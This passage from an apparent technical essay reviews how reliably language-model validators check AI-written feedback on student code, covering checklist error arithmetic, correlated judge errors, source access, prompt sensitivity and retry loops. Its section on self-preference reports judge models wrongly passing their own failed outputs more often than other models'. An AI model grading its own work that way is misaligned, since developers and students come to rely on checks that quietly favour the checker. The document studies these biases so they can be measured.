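Simple searches can catch a validator's mistakes. One judge in Borisov and colleagues' study reported that a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025, mentioned in a summary, was made up. The X-ray was in the patient's record, and a search for "4 April" would have found it.

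Code can check much less of a checklist than developers might hope. Han and Kim used an editor model to try to match 75 criteria to four programs, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting and overlap with the source text. It found no matches. The criteria came from existing rubrics that weren't written with code in mind, so a developer can do better by deliberately splitting criteria between code and the model. For "does not give the corrected code", a program can search the comment for `s >= 50`, but the model has to check for a solution in words, such as "include fifty itself".

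A middle option is a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, built a checker from such a model. On answers based closely on source passages, it found 92.7% of the errors, about as many as a language model did (91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. But it flagged 92% of correct summaries, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. Feedback often paraphrases students' work, so this kind of checker probably suits it poorly.

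### One call for the whole list, or one per criterion?

A validator can check all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. A single call is cheaper and faster, but one criterion can affect the verdict on another.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the effect on medical conversations with up to ten criteria each. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, 89% of individual verdicts were the same in both modes, but the full set matched for only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs in the same mode agreed at least 98% of the time, so the differences weren't random variation. Changing only the order of the list also changed some verdicts.

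The 36% overstates the problem for a pass/fail check, since a comment that fails two criteria still fails if one verdict flips. It also doesn't show which mode is more accurate. The differences in accuracy look small. In Huynh and colleagues' essay study, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of organisation was 0.50 with separate calls and 0.45 with one call, but for spelling and grammar the single call did slightly better (0.39 against 0.36).

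Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether cheap models that return only probabilities could replace language-model judges. On about 5,000 verdicts from seven benchmarks, the cheap models often could, whether the language models read all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by far less.

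A reasonable approach is to start by checking all the criteria in one call, repeat it a few times with the list shuffled, and give a criterion its own call if its verdict keeps changing. I'm inclined to check accuracy separately in any case, because it requires the most checking.

### Must every item pass?

The alternative to requiring a yes on every line is to add up points and set a pass mark. With five criteria worth 20 points each and a pass mark of 80, the original comment on `count_passes` passes even though it gives away the answer. A comment that makes a false claim about the code can also pass.

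*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a related problem. A simple weighted sum counts each criterion separately, but some criteria matter only if others are met. For example, clear advice on what to do next doesn't help if the comment's diagnosis of the bug is wrong.

Requiring every item to pass avoids this, but it makes long lists harsh. Suppose there are ten criteria, and the validator wrongly fails each one on 2% of valid feedback. If the errors are independent, a valid comment passes all ten with probability

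0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817,

so the validator rejects about 18% of valid feedback. In general, with *n* criteria and a false rejection rate of *r* on each, the overall rate is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ:

| Number of criteria | *r* = 1% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 16 | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| 23 (the longest list in *RefineBench*) | 21% | 37% | 69% |

To reject no more than 5% of valid feedback with ten criteria, the validator would need an error rate of about 0.5% on each.

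Real error rates can be far above 2%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges accepted only 22% to 49% of the rubric items that people had marked as satisfied. The judges were apparently much stricter about partly satisfied items. GPT-4o did better on Cao and colleagues' four components, agreeing with the coders on 86% to 98% of verdicts. But if its errors were independent, it would get all four verdicts right on only about 73% of drafts.

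Long lists can also make a validator look better at catching bad feedback than it is. Suppose a comment has one real fault, and the validator misses it half the time when applying the relevant criterion. Adding nine other criteria, each with a 2% false rejection rate, lowers the comment's chance of approval from 50% to 42%. But the extra rejections are for faults that don't exist, so the refiner receives the wrong instructions.

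### When the errors are correlated

The 18% figure depends on the errors being independent. If the same 2% of valid comments fail all ten criteria, the validator rejects only 2% of them. If no valid comment fails more than one criterion, it rejects 20%.

Real validators probably fall between these limits. For example, suppose a validator judges nine comments in ten perfectly, but the tenth is very short, and on such comments it wrongly fails each criterion 20% of the time. The average is still 2% per criterion, but the overall false rejection rate is about 9%, half the rate we would see if errors were independent. All of these false rejections fall on short comments, 89% of which are wrongly rejected.

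One reason to expect correlation is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in essay scores from 12 model judges. After accounting for essay quality, a judge's scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26 (range 0.15 to 0.49). The study also found that such figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, so they can't be used directly to correct the 18%.

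Correlated errors between criteria help valid feedback get through, but they make a second check for the same fault less useful. Two criteria that each miss a false claim half the time would together miss it 25% of the time if their errors were independent, and 50% if they were identical. Using a different model for the second check may not help much. When Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that one of their cheap models made with the most confidence, they found that language-model judges repeated the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if errors were independent.

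Developers can measure the overall false rejection rate by running the whole checklist on feedback that people have accepted. If the rate is too high, they can remove criteria that overlap or that almost all feedback already meets. They can also let a comment pass with one fault in style or tone, which is probably a good rule, while still rejecting any comment that makes a false claim. In the ten-criterion example, allowing one failure on any criterion would reduce false rejections from 18% to under 2%, but it would be a bad rule for accuracy.

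### DeanLLM: sixteen criteria against human labels

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a validator on educational feedback. Its "tutor" model writes feedback on a student's assignment, and its "dean" model reviews the feedback before the student sees it. The dean can choose between several drafts, approve one or ask for another.

The dean's rubric has 16 dimensions:

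- **Content quality** (six dimensions, each rated 0, 1 or 2): alignment with the assignment's goals, specificity, motivational tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
- **Educational effectiveness** (seven, each present or absent): whether the feedback covers the goal, current performance and next steps, and whether it addresses the task, the process, the student's management of their own learning, or the student as a person.
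- **Hallucinations** (three, each present or absent): whether the feedback contradicts the assignment or submission, itself, or known facts.

For the test, the team made synthetic versions of real computer science assignments and submissions. Eight models from OpenAI and Google each wrote feedback on 25 submissions, for a total of 200 pieces. Three researchers first labelled the same 16 pieces, reaching a kappa of 0.637, then divided the rest.

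Four OpenAI models acted as the dean, first with the rubric alone and then with labelled examples added to the prompt. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 100 sets of human labels, on 45 sets with written explanations, or on both. The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa. In cells with two figures, the second is the result with examples in the prompt.

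| Validator | Content quality | Educational effectiveness | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.013 / 0.016 | 0.517 / 0.515 | 0.115 / 0.138 |
| o4-mini | 0.074 / 0.077 | 0.464 / 0.490 | 0.145 / 0.116 |
| o3 | 0.012 / −0.004 | 0.483 / 0.458 | 0.300 / 0.351 |
| o3-pro | 0.008 / −0.019 | 0.476 / 0.489 | 0.308 / 0.430 |
| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on labels | 0.315 | 0.457 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on labels with explanations | 0.000 | 0.332 | 0.237 |
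| GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on both | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.175 |
| Human coders, average | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.704 |

On educational effectiveness, the prompted models did about as well as the human coders. These dimensions cover whether the feedback contains a certain kind of remark, which is close to the yes-or-no form recommended above. On content quality, the prompted models' agreement was close to chance, with kappas from −0.019 to 0.077. Examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

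The models matched 59% to 66% of the content labels, but giving every comment the most common rating would have matched 67.5%. Fine-tuning on labels raised the match rate to 73.7% and kappa to 0.315, well below the human coders' kappa.

The hallucination results may be too favourable to o3 and o3-pro. The coders could consult these models' labels and explanations while labelling hallucinations, although they made the final decision themselves. The two models scored highest among the prompted validators, and it's hard to know how much of o3-pro's score of 0.430 reflects skill rather than its influence on the coders' labels.

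Adding explanations to the training data made the results worse. On content quality, both versions trained with explanations scored exactly the same as a validator that gave every comment the same rating. However, the team had only 45 explanations, which the coders had written mainly for difficult cases, and the model was trained to produce long explanations along with 16 labels. The result is a reason to be cautious about small sets of explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations are harmful in general.

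Most of this is not visible in Qian and colleagues' overall kappa. The plain GPT-4.1 validator scored 0.597 overall, higher than its score on any of the three groups. This can happen because the usual label differs between dimensions. Tone is usually good and contradictions are usually absent, so a validator that gives those labels by default will match many of the correct ones without judging the individual comment. Anyone testing a validator should therefore calculate kappa separately for each criterion.

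The human coders' labels were also more strongly correlated across dimensions than the fine-tuned validator's, most of which had correlations near zero. Qian and colleagues see the validator's low correlations as an advantage, because a friendly tone is less likely to hide a factual error. The low correlations also suggest that the independence assumption might not be far off for this validator, although correlations between verdicts aren't the same as correlations between errors.

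The team then used the version fine-tuned on labels to grade 2,000 pieces of feedback from ten models. It flagged a hallucination in 19.5% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and in 0.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its kappa on hallucinations was 0.362, so those rates are rough estimates at best.

The study didn't test what happens after the dean rejects feedback. The design calls for rejected feedback to be regenerated, but in the experiment no tutor model revised anything and no student received the feedback.

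### What the validator must see

The validator needs the student's code and the exercise as well as the feedback. Given only the comment "line 4 leaves out a score of exactly 50", it can't check whether the comment is true. Even with the code, it needs the exercise, because if the task were to select scores above 50, the code would be correct and the comment would be wrong.

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets to test how much a judge's verdicts depend on seeing the source. They gave the same judge the same output with and without its source, and compared the verdicts with existing labels. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. The judge found no error in three separate runs without the passages, but when given them, it identified one that listed a price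 of $100 to $300 per square foot.

A better judge didn't make up for the missing source. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 factual claims. The score below is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims the judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Lowest of the three judges | Highest of the three judges |
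|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Claim and source document | 77.5% | 79.5% |

Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet their scores without the source were within about two points of each other. The source helped less on long documents, where it raised a judge's score only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because the judge couldn't make good use of so much text.

A judge that can't see the source may flag nearly everything, correct or not. In a test on 632 sentences from news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones. In a feedback loop, these false alarms would lead the validator to reject correct feedback.

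It matters which material the judge receives:

- **The wrong source is worse than none.** When the team substituted a passage from another question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right source reduced them to 7.5. Cao and colleagues' system sometimes retrieved the wrong course slides, so this isn't a remote possibility.
- **A model answer can mislead.** Adding a correct reference summary to the news article more than doubled the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged, from 31% to 70%. The judge seemed to treat anything missing from the reference as an error. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped.
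- **A small part of the source may be enough.** When the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% for the full source. False alarms rose slightly.

The second finding is difficult to apply to feedback on programming, because most exercises have many correct solutions. A validator that sees only one reference solution might reject an accurate comment on a student's different approach. It is probably safer to give the validator the exercise and its unit tests, since they specify what any solution must do.

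Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Asking the judge to restate the source before giving a verdict made the results worse.

### Acting on advice from a judge without the source

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its work on a judge's advice. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B each revised their own responses, 1,080 in total, to instructions with precise requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program, rather than a model, then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revisions met.

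The judge without the source saw only the response. Other versions of the experiment used advice from a judge that had also seen the instruction, an exact list of the failed requirements, or only a request to revise. The team repeated the experiment with factual questions, where the judge lacked only the background material, and with arithmetic problems, where it lacked the problem.

| After one revision | Requirements met | Factual questions correct | Arithmetic problems correct |
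|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Advice from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Advice from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following task, advice from the judge without the source was clearly worse than no advice. With the advice, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When simply told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly criticised 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 broke because of changes the models made elsewhere. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

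The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On factual questions, bad advice and no advice did about equally badly. On arithmetic, telling the model to revise without giving a reason was by far the most harmful option because it led the model to change correct answers. The judge with the source didn't reliably help on either task, but when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, it improved results on all three tasks, while the judge without the source still made them worse. The models doing the revising were small, and stronger ones might be better at ignoring bad advice.

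Developers are more likely to hide part of the task from a validator by mistake than all of it, so the team tested a version where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, and ended almost 14 points below the result of simply telling the model to revise. The same thing could happen in a feedback system if the generator received an instructor's rule, such as "don't mention loops before week 4", but the validator did not.

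## How often does a validator pass feedback that is wrong?

Validators often pass feedback that is wrong, even when they can see the exercise and the student's code. Jain and colleagues tested 14 validators on feedback they had generated for high-school students' Python programs. Most passed more than three quarters of the invalid comments.

Each of the 14 models wrote feedback on every program, then checked its own feedback and that of the other models. The validator received the exercise, the student's program, the test results and the generator's corrected version of the program. Its instructions were to find the student's mistakes, compare the two programs, then label each comment valid or invalid and explain why.

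Experts had labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the generators and judged about 7.5% invalid. Four fifths of the invalid comments made a wrong suggestion, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. A correct comment counted as valid even if it gave the fix away, so the study measures how well validators catch false statements, not how well they apply a full checklist.

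Most validators passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also passed the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Only 2% of the invalid comments were rejected by all 14 validators. The paper gives both 26% and 29% as the share that none of them rejected.

The validators in the study may have passed more wrong comments because the same generator produced both the comments and the corrected program. If it misdiagnosed the bug, it could produce a wrong comment and a wrong program that seemed to support it. Running the corrected program against the exercise's tests would expose some of these cases without a language model.

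Another 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable. The validator had to copy each comment and its line number beside the verdict, and the copy often didn't match the original. Some validators also returned made-up labels such as "partially valid". Looser text matching reduced the unusable share to 3.5%. A developer can avoid much of this by numbering the comments and asking only for the number, the verdict and the reason. The loop still needs a rule for unreadable verdicts, and the safest is to repeat the check and never count one as a pass.

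### Why accuracy hides the problem

Suppose that 92.5% of comments are valid and that a validator has a true acceptance rate of 96% and a false acceptance rate of 75%. By the formula given earlier, its precision of acceptance is about 94%, so the check raises the share of valid feedback by only 1.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 comments, it rejects 19 bad ones and 37 good ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes that trigger unnecessary retries.

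As in the earlier invented example, passing everything would be more accurate (92.5%, against 91% for this validator).

The table applies the same calculation to other checks from the study:

| Check | Valid comments rejected (of 925) | Invalid comments passed (of 75) | Share of passed comments that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 | 92.5% |
| Typical single validator | 37 | 56 | 94.0% |
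| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 35 | 95.7% |
| Rejection by any 4 of the 14 validators | 42 | 52 | 94.5% |

Feedback passed by Gemini 2.5 Pro contains the fewest errors, but the model achieves this by rejecting about one in six valid comments. That may be acceptable for training data, where another sample is easy to generate, but it is harder to justify when a student is waiting for feedback.

As the generator improves, the validator rejects more good comments for each bad one it catches. If 98% of the comments were valid, the typical validator would reject 39 good comments and catch 5 bad ones out of every 1,000 comments it checked.

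### Voting and vetoes

Adding more validators and taking a majority vote doesn't help much when validators are lenient, because most of them accept most of the bad comments. When Jain and colleagues passed every comment that at least 8 of the 14 validators accepted, they caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones.

A veto that fails a comment if any four validators reject it worked better. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. But as the table shows, running 14 checks raises the share of valid feedback by only about half a percentage point more than running one does. Finding that four was the best number also required human labels, and a different set of validators might need a different number.

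The veto is more useful for estimating how good a generator is overall, which was the team's main aim. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 2.8 percentage points once the team had repaired the unusable verdicts. The largest error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 17.6 points for the worst single validator. In the table, the veto wrongly rejects 42 comments and wrongly passes 52. These 94 errors largely cancel out, so it passes 93.5% of comments when 92.5% are valid.

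The team's most accurate method was a regression that estimates each validator's error rates from human labels and uses them to correct the pass rates. With labelled feedback from five generators, its largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. The regression estimates how much of a generator's feedback is bad, but it can't identify which comments to withhold.

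Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, helps explain why extra validators add so little. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

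where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%), and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

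Panels can still be useful. Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the human answers. A developer without labels might pick a poor one, and a panel would guard against that. The test also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the correlation may be different for plain factual errors. But a developer who has labels should probably use them to choose one good validator before paying for several.

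### Newer judges and explicit rules

The validators in the programming study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some newer models do much better on a related task. *COMPLIBENCH*, described earlier, contains 318 simulated customer-service conversations with an average of 3.7 broken rules each. For every reply by the agent, the judge has to identify the rule that applies and decide whether the reply breaks it. To make the test hard, Yang and colleagues searched for violations that another model judge had missed.

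The ranges below cover healthcare, insurance and airline businesses. The right-hand column is stricter than a true acceptance rate because the judge also had to name the correct guideline.

| Judge | Broken rules detected | Compliant replies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87–93% | 73–79% |
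| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% |
| Qwen3-8B (a small open model) | 26–32% | 44–49% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% |

Gemini 3 Pro missed only 5% to 9% of the violations, while the typical validator in the programming study missed over 75% of the invalid comments. Part of the difference must come from the task. These guidelines are explicit, and the violations are visible in the text, such as an agent asking for the wrong information. Finding them is more like checking whether a comment gives away the corrected code than checking whether everything it states about the code is true.

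The answer key is also less certain than human labels. A reply counts as a violation if the simulated agent was following a deliberately altered rule, and models checked whether it had followed that rule. Newer validators are probably better at checking feedback on student work too, but this benchmark doesn't measure that.

A validator that caught 90% of invalid comments and passed 90% of valid ones would raise the share of valid feedback from 92.5% to 99.1%, but it would still reject more valid comments than invalid ones.

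The small fine-tuned customer-service model is encouraging for developers with a limited budget. It learned from 1,400 synthetic airline examples, with reasoning supplied by GPT-5, and did about as well for the two other businesses as it did for the airline. However, its training and test conversations came from the same pipeline, so it may partly have learned the kinds of rule-breaking that pipeline generates. *DeanLLM* is less encouraging, because its fine-tuned validator stayed well below the human coders on content quality.

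Yang and colleagues also reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70% of these cases, GPT-5 had matched the reply to the wrong guideline, often one for a different stage of the conversation. A short checklist that applies in full to every comment should avoid many of these errors. In another 16%, GPT-5 accepted a reply that did something similar to what the guideline required. For example, the agent kept helping a customer it should have transferred to a person.

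### When validators are too strict

GPT-5 also made the opposite mistake, reporting violations in some compliant replies. In one conversation, the guideline required the agent to promise to send a link to the customer's "selected contact channel", and the agent said it would send the link to "this call channel". GPT-5 reported a violation, although the two meant the same thing because an earlier step had established that everything would go through the call. Among 208 errors on compliant replies, 12% came from enforcing requirements that the guideline didn't contain.

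In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, mostly ones used to train reasoning models. They found that model judges usually err by accepting wrong answers, while programs that compare an answer with an answer key usually err by rejecting correct ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

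One exception in the review, a specialised mathematics model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that developers can't infer from a checker's type alone which error it will make more often, because that depends on what the checker tests and who built it.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to find errors in German letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and prompt, they found between 13% and 90% of the errors that experts considered harmful. The combination that found 90% also raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the experts was the lowest of all. With the same prompt, a version of that model that reasons before answering found only 62% of the harmful errors, but its reports of errors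 were more often correct.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents at work. They altered 16 records to break a rubric and another 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one good record, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly flagged four good records. The samples are too small to rank the two models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strictest validator in the programming study, so its strictness may carry over between tasks.

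Developers are more likely to notice when a validator is too strict than when it is too lenient, because rejecting good feedback leads to extra retries and withheld feedback, while passing wrong feedback makes the generator look good.

### Better generators make errors harder to catch

A validator's error rates also depend on which model's work it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems with known answers and check one another's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

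Problem difficulty mainly affected how often validators rejected correct solutions. Validators tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were checking. On hard problems, their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected more correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, validators in the study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Beginners' programming exercises are easy for current models, which may be why validators there pass nearly all valid comments.

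Using a stronger validator helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, more capable models were barely better at checking solutions.

If the same pattern holds for feedback, a validator's measured error rates will go out of date when the developer upgrades the generator. The new generator will make fewer mistakes, but the validator will catch a smaller share of them. The regression by Jain and colleagues assumes that each validator's error rates are the same for every generator, which worked well for the six labelled generators but may fail for a much better one.

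A validator can help developers who want to use a cheaper generator. With GPT-4o as the validator on fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between a small Gemma 2 model and one three times its size shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Is a model a poor validator of its own text?

Many pipelines use the same model both to write feedback and to check it, as Cao and colleagues did for course feedback. The model may then show self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output.

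In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested self-preference with yes-or-no criteria, which makes their study the most relevant one for checklists. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own output on a criterion it had failed, then divided that rate by the same rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

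| Task | Lowest ratio of 12 judges | Highest ratio of 12 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as "no commas" | 0.98 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 1.47 (GPT-5) |
| Writing code that passes unit tests | 0.83 (Qwen3 235B) | 20.15 (GPT-5) |
| Answering medical questions | 0.71 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1.54 (GPT-5) |

The effect was small and uncertain on precise instructions. Only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

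The effect was much clearer on code. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct and it rarely passed other models' failures. A model that passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing the code may also misread it when checking the code, and so pass bad code without favouritism in the usual sense.

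Other researchers argue that much apparent self-preference has other causes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, and proposes comparing its scores with an independent standard. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this kind of adjustment with a statistical model and still finds that judges favour themselves and models from the same family. The direction varies, though. In *UDA* (2025), the difference between judges' scores for their own answers and the scores other judges gave ranges from −38% to +90%.

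The strongest evidence that self-preference can disappear comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A validator's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the feedback.

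Models may also favour text written by models in general. Pakull and colleagues had model judges choose between discharge summaries written by people and by a model. All the judges favoured the model's summaries more than the experts did. One judge was the model that had written those summaries, but other judges favoured them even more strongly, so recognising its own work can't be the main explanation. Using another company's model as the validator wouldn't solve this.

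Using a different model as the validator is still a sensible precaution, especially for criteria the generator handles poorly. In the instruction-following test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. A different model can also be far too lenient, as most of the validators in the programming study were, so measuring its error rates is still necessary.

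### Wording, formatting and repeated checks

A validator may also change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Pakull and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same patient letters, and the pass-or-fail verdicts differed in 6.5% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the judge. Repeated runs of Qwen3-32B were more consistent in the test of checklist order described earlier, where they agreed at least 98% of the time. Even occasional changes matter when a loop checks the same comment more than once.

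Changes to the prompt had larger and less predictable effects. Adding detailed rules raised the error detection rate of four of the six medical judges by 7 to 10 percentage points, but lowered another's by about 10. Adding examples raised one judge's rate by almost 17 points and lowered another's by almost 15. A prompt that works well with one validator therefore needs retesting when the developer changes the model.

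Dev and colleagues changed only the blank lines, spacing or indentation of responses and checked whether judges still gave the expected verdict. On a benchmark of harmful content, the four judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 62% after these changes, compared with 68% on exact copies of the original responses, so formatting probably explains a drop of 6 to 18 points. On a benchmark about national security, the drop was between 1 and 11 points. These estimates are rough because most tests used only about ten responses, so a single verdict can shift a judge's score by 10 points.

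In the same study, a model rewrote responses so that the correct verdict flipped. The judges gave the new correct verdict only 50% of the time on the national security benchmark and 63% of the time on the harmful content benchmark. These samples are just as small, but missing a reversal of meaning is a more serious fault than reacting to a blank line.

Superficial text that adds nothing to an answer can also make some judges more likely to accept it when it is wrong.

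Yes-or-no verdicts avoid one kind of inconsistency. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that one judge's scores conflicted with its own choice between two answers in 23.3% of cases.

Developers can test a validator's stability on a few dozen comments that people have already labelled. They can run it twice on each comment with the same prompt, then once more with different spacing, and count how many verdicts change. The spacing inside Python code should stay the same because changing indentation can change what the program does.

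## What does retrying do to the feedback that gets through?

Each retry gives the generator another chance to write valid feedback and the validator another chance to pass invalid feedback. A short calculation shows the net effect for regeneration, assuming that attempts at the same task are independent. It doesn't cover repair, because each repaired draft depends on the one before.

### The success formula

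Let *p* be the chance that a fresh draft is valid. As before, *t* and *f* are the validator's true and false acceptance rates. An attempt can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A valid draft passes | *a* = *tp* |
| An invalid draft passes | *f*(1 − *p*) |
| The validator rejects the draft | 1 − *s*, where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) |

To deliver valid feedback on the second attempt, the loop has to reject the first draft and then pass a valid one, which has probability *a*(1 − *s*). For the third attempt the probability is *a*(1 − *s*)², and so on. Adding these up over *N* attempts gives the chance of delivering valid feedback:

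*a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The first factor, *a* / *s*, is the chance that a draft that passes is valid, which is the precision of acceptance defined earlier with *p* in place of *g*. The second factor is the chance that at least one draft passes within *N* attempts. The remaining share of tasks, (1 − *s*)ᴺ, runs out of attempts and goes to a person.

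More attempts push the second factor towards 1, so the chance of delivering valid feedback rises towards *a* / *s* but never exceeds it. On any one task, a draft that passes on the fifth attempt is as likely to be valid as one that passes on the first. To raise *a* / *s*, a developer needs a better generator, or a validator that passes fewer invalid drafts for each valid one.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for a slightly different system, which draws all *N* candidates at once and picks at random among those that pass. The formula also applies to retrying because the first accepted draft is, in effect, a random accepted draft. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling for a loop with no retry limit, which needs 1 / *s* attempts on average.

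### A thousand comments

Suppose a course needs 1,000 comments. The generator produces valid drafts 80% of the time, and the validator passes 95% of valid drafts and 60% of invalid ones. This validator is stricter than most of those Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback. Then *a* = 0.76 and *s* = 0.88, so the ceiling is about 86%.

With one attempt, the loop delivers 760 valid comments and 120 invalid ones, and escalates 120 tasks. With three attempts, it delivers about 862 valid comments and 136 invalid ones, and escalates about 2. This looks like a good trade because people have about 118 fewer cases to handle, and in about 102 of them the student gets valid feedback. In the other 16, the student gets invalid feedback on work a person would otherwise have looked at.

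The calculation treats every task as equally hard. Suppose instead that 800 of the tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of a valid draft, and 200 are hard, with a 20% chance. The average is still 80%, so the totals after one attempt don't change. After three attempts, though, the loop delivers about 164 invalid comments and escalates about 7 tasks.

| Validator and tasks | Attempts | Valid delivered | Invalid delivered | Escalated |
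|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.6, either mix of tasks | 1 | 760 | 120 | 120 |
| *f* = 0.6, equally hard | 3 | 862 | 136 | 2 |
| *f* = 0.6, easy and hard | 3 | 829 | 164 | 7 |
| *f* = 0.1, either mix of tasks | 1 | 760 | 20 | 220 |
| *f* = 0.1, equally hard | 3 | 964 | 25 | 11 |
| *f* = 0.1, easy and hard | 3 | 881 | 41 | 78 |

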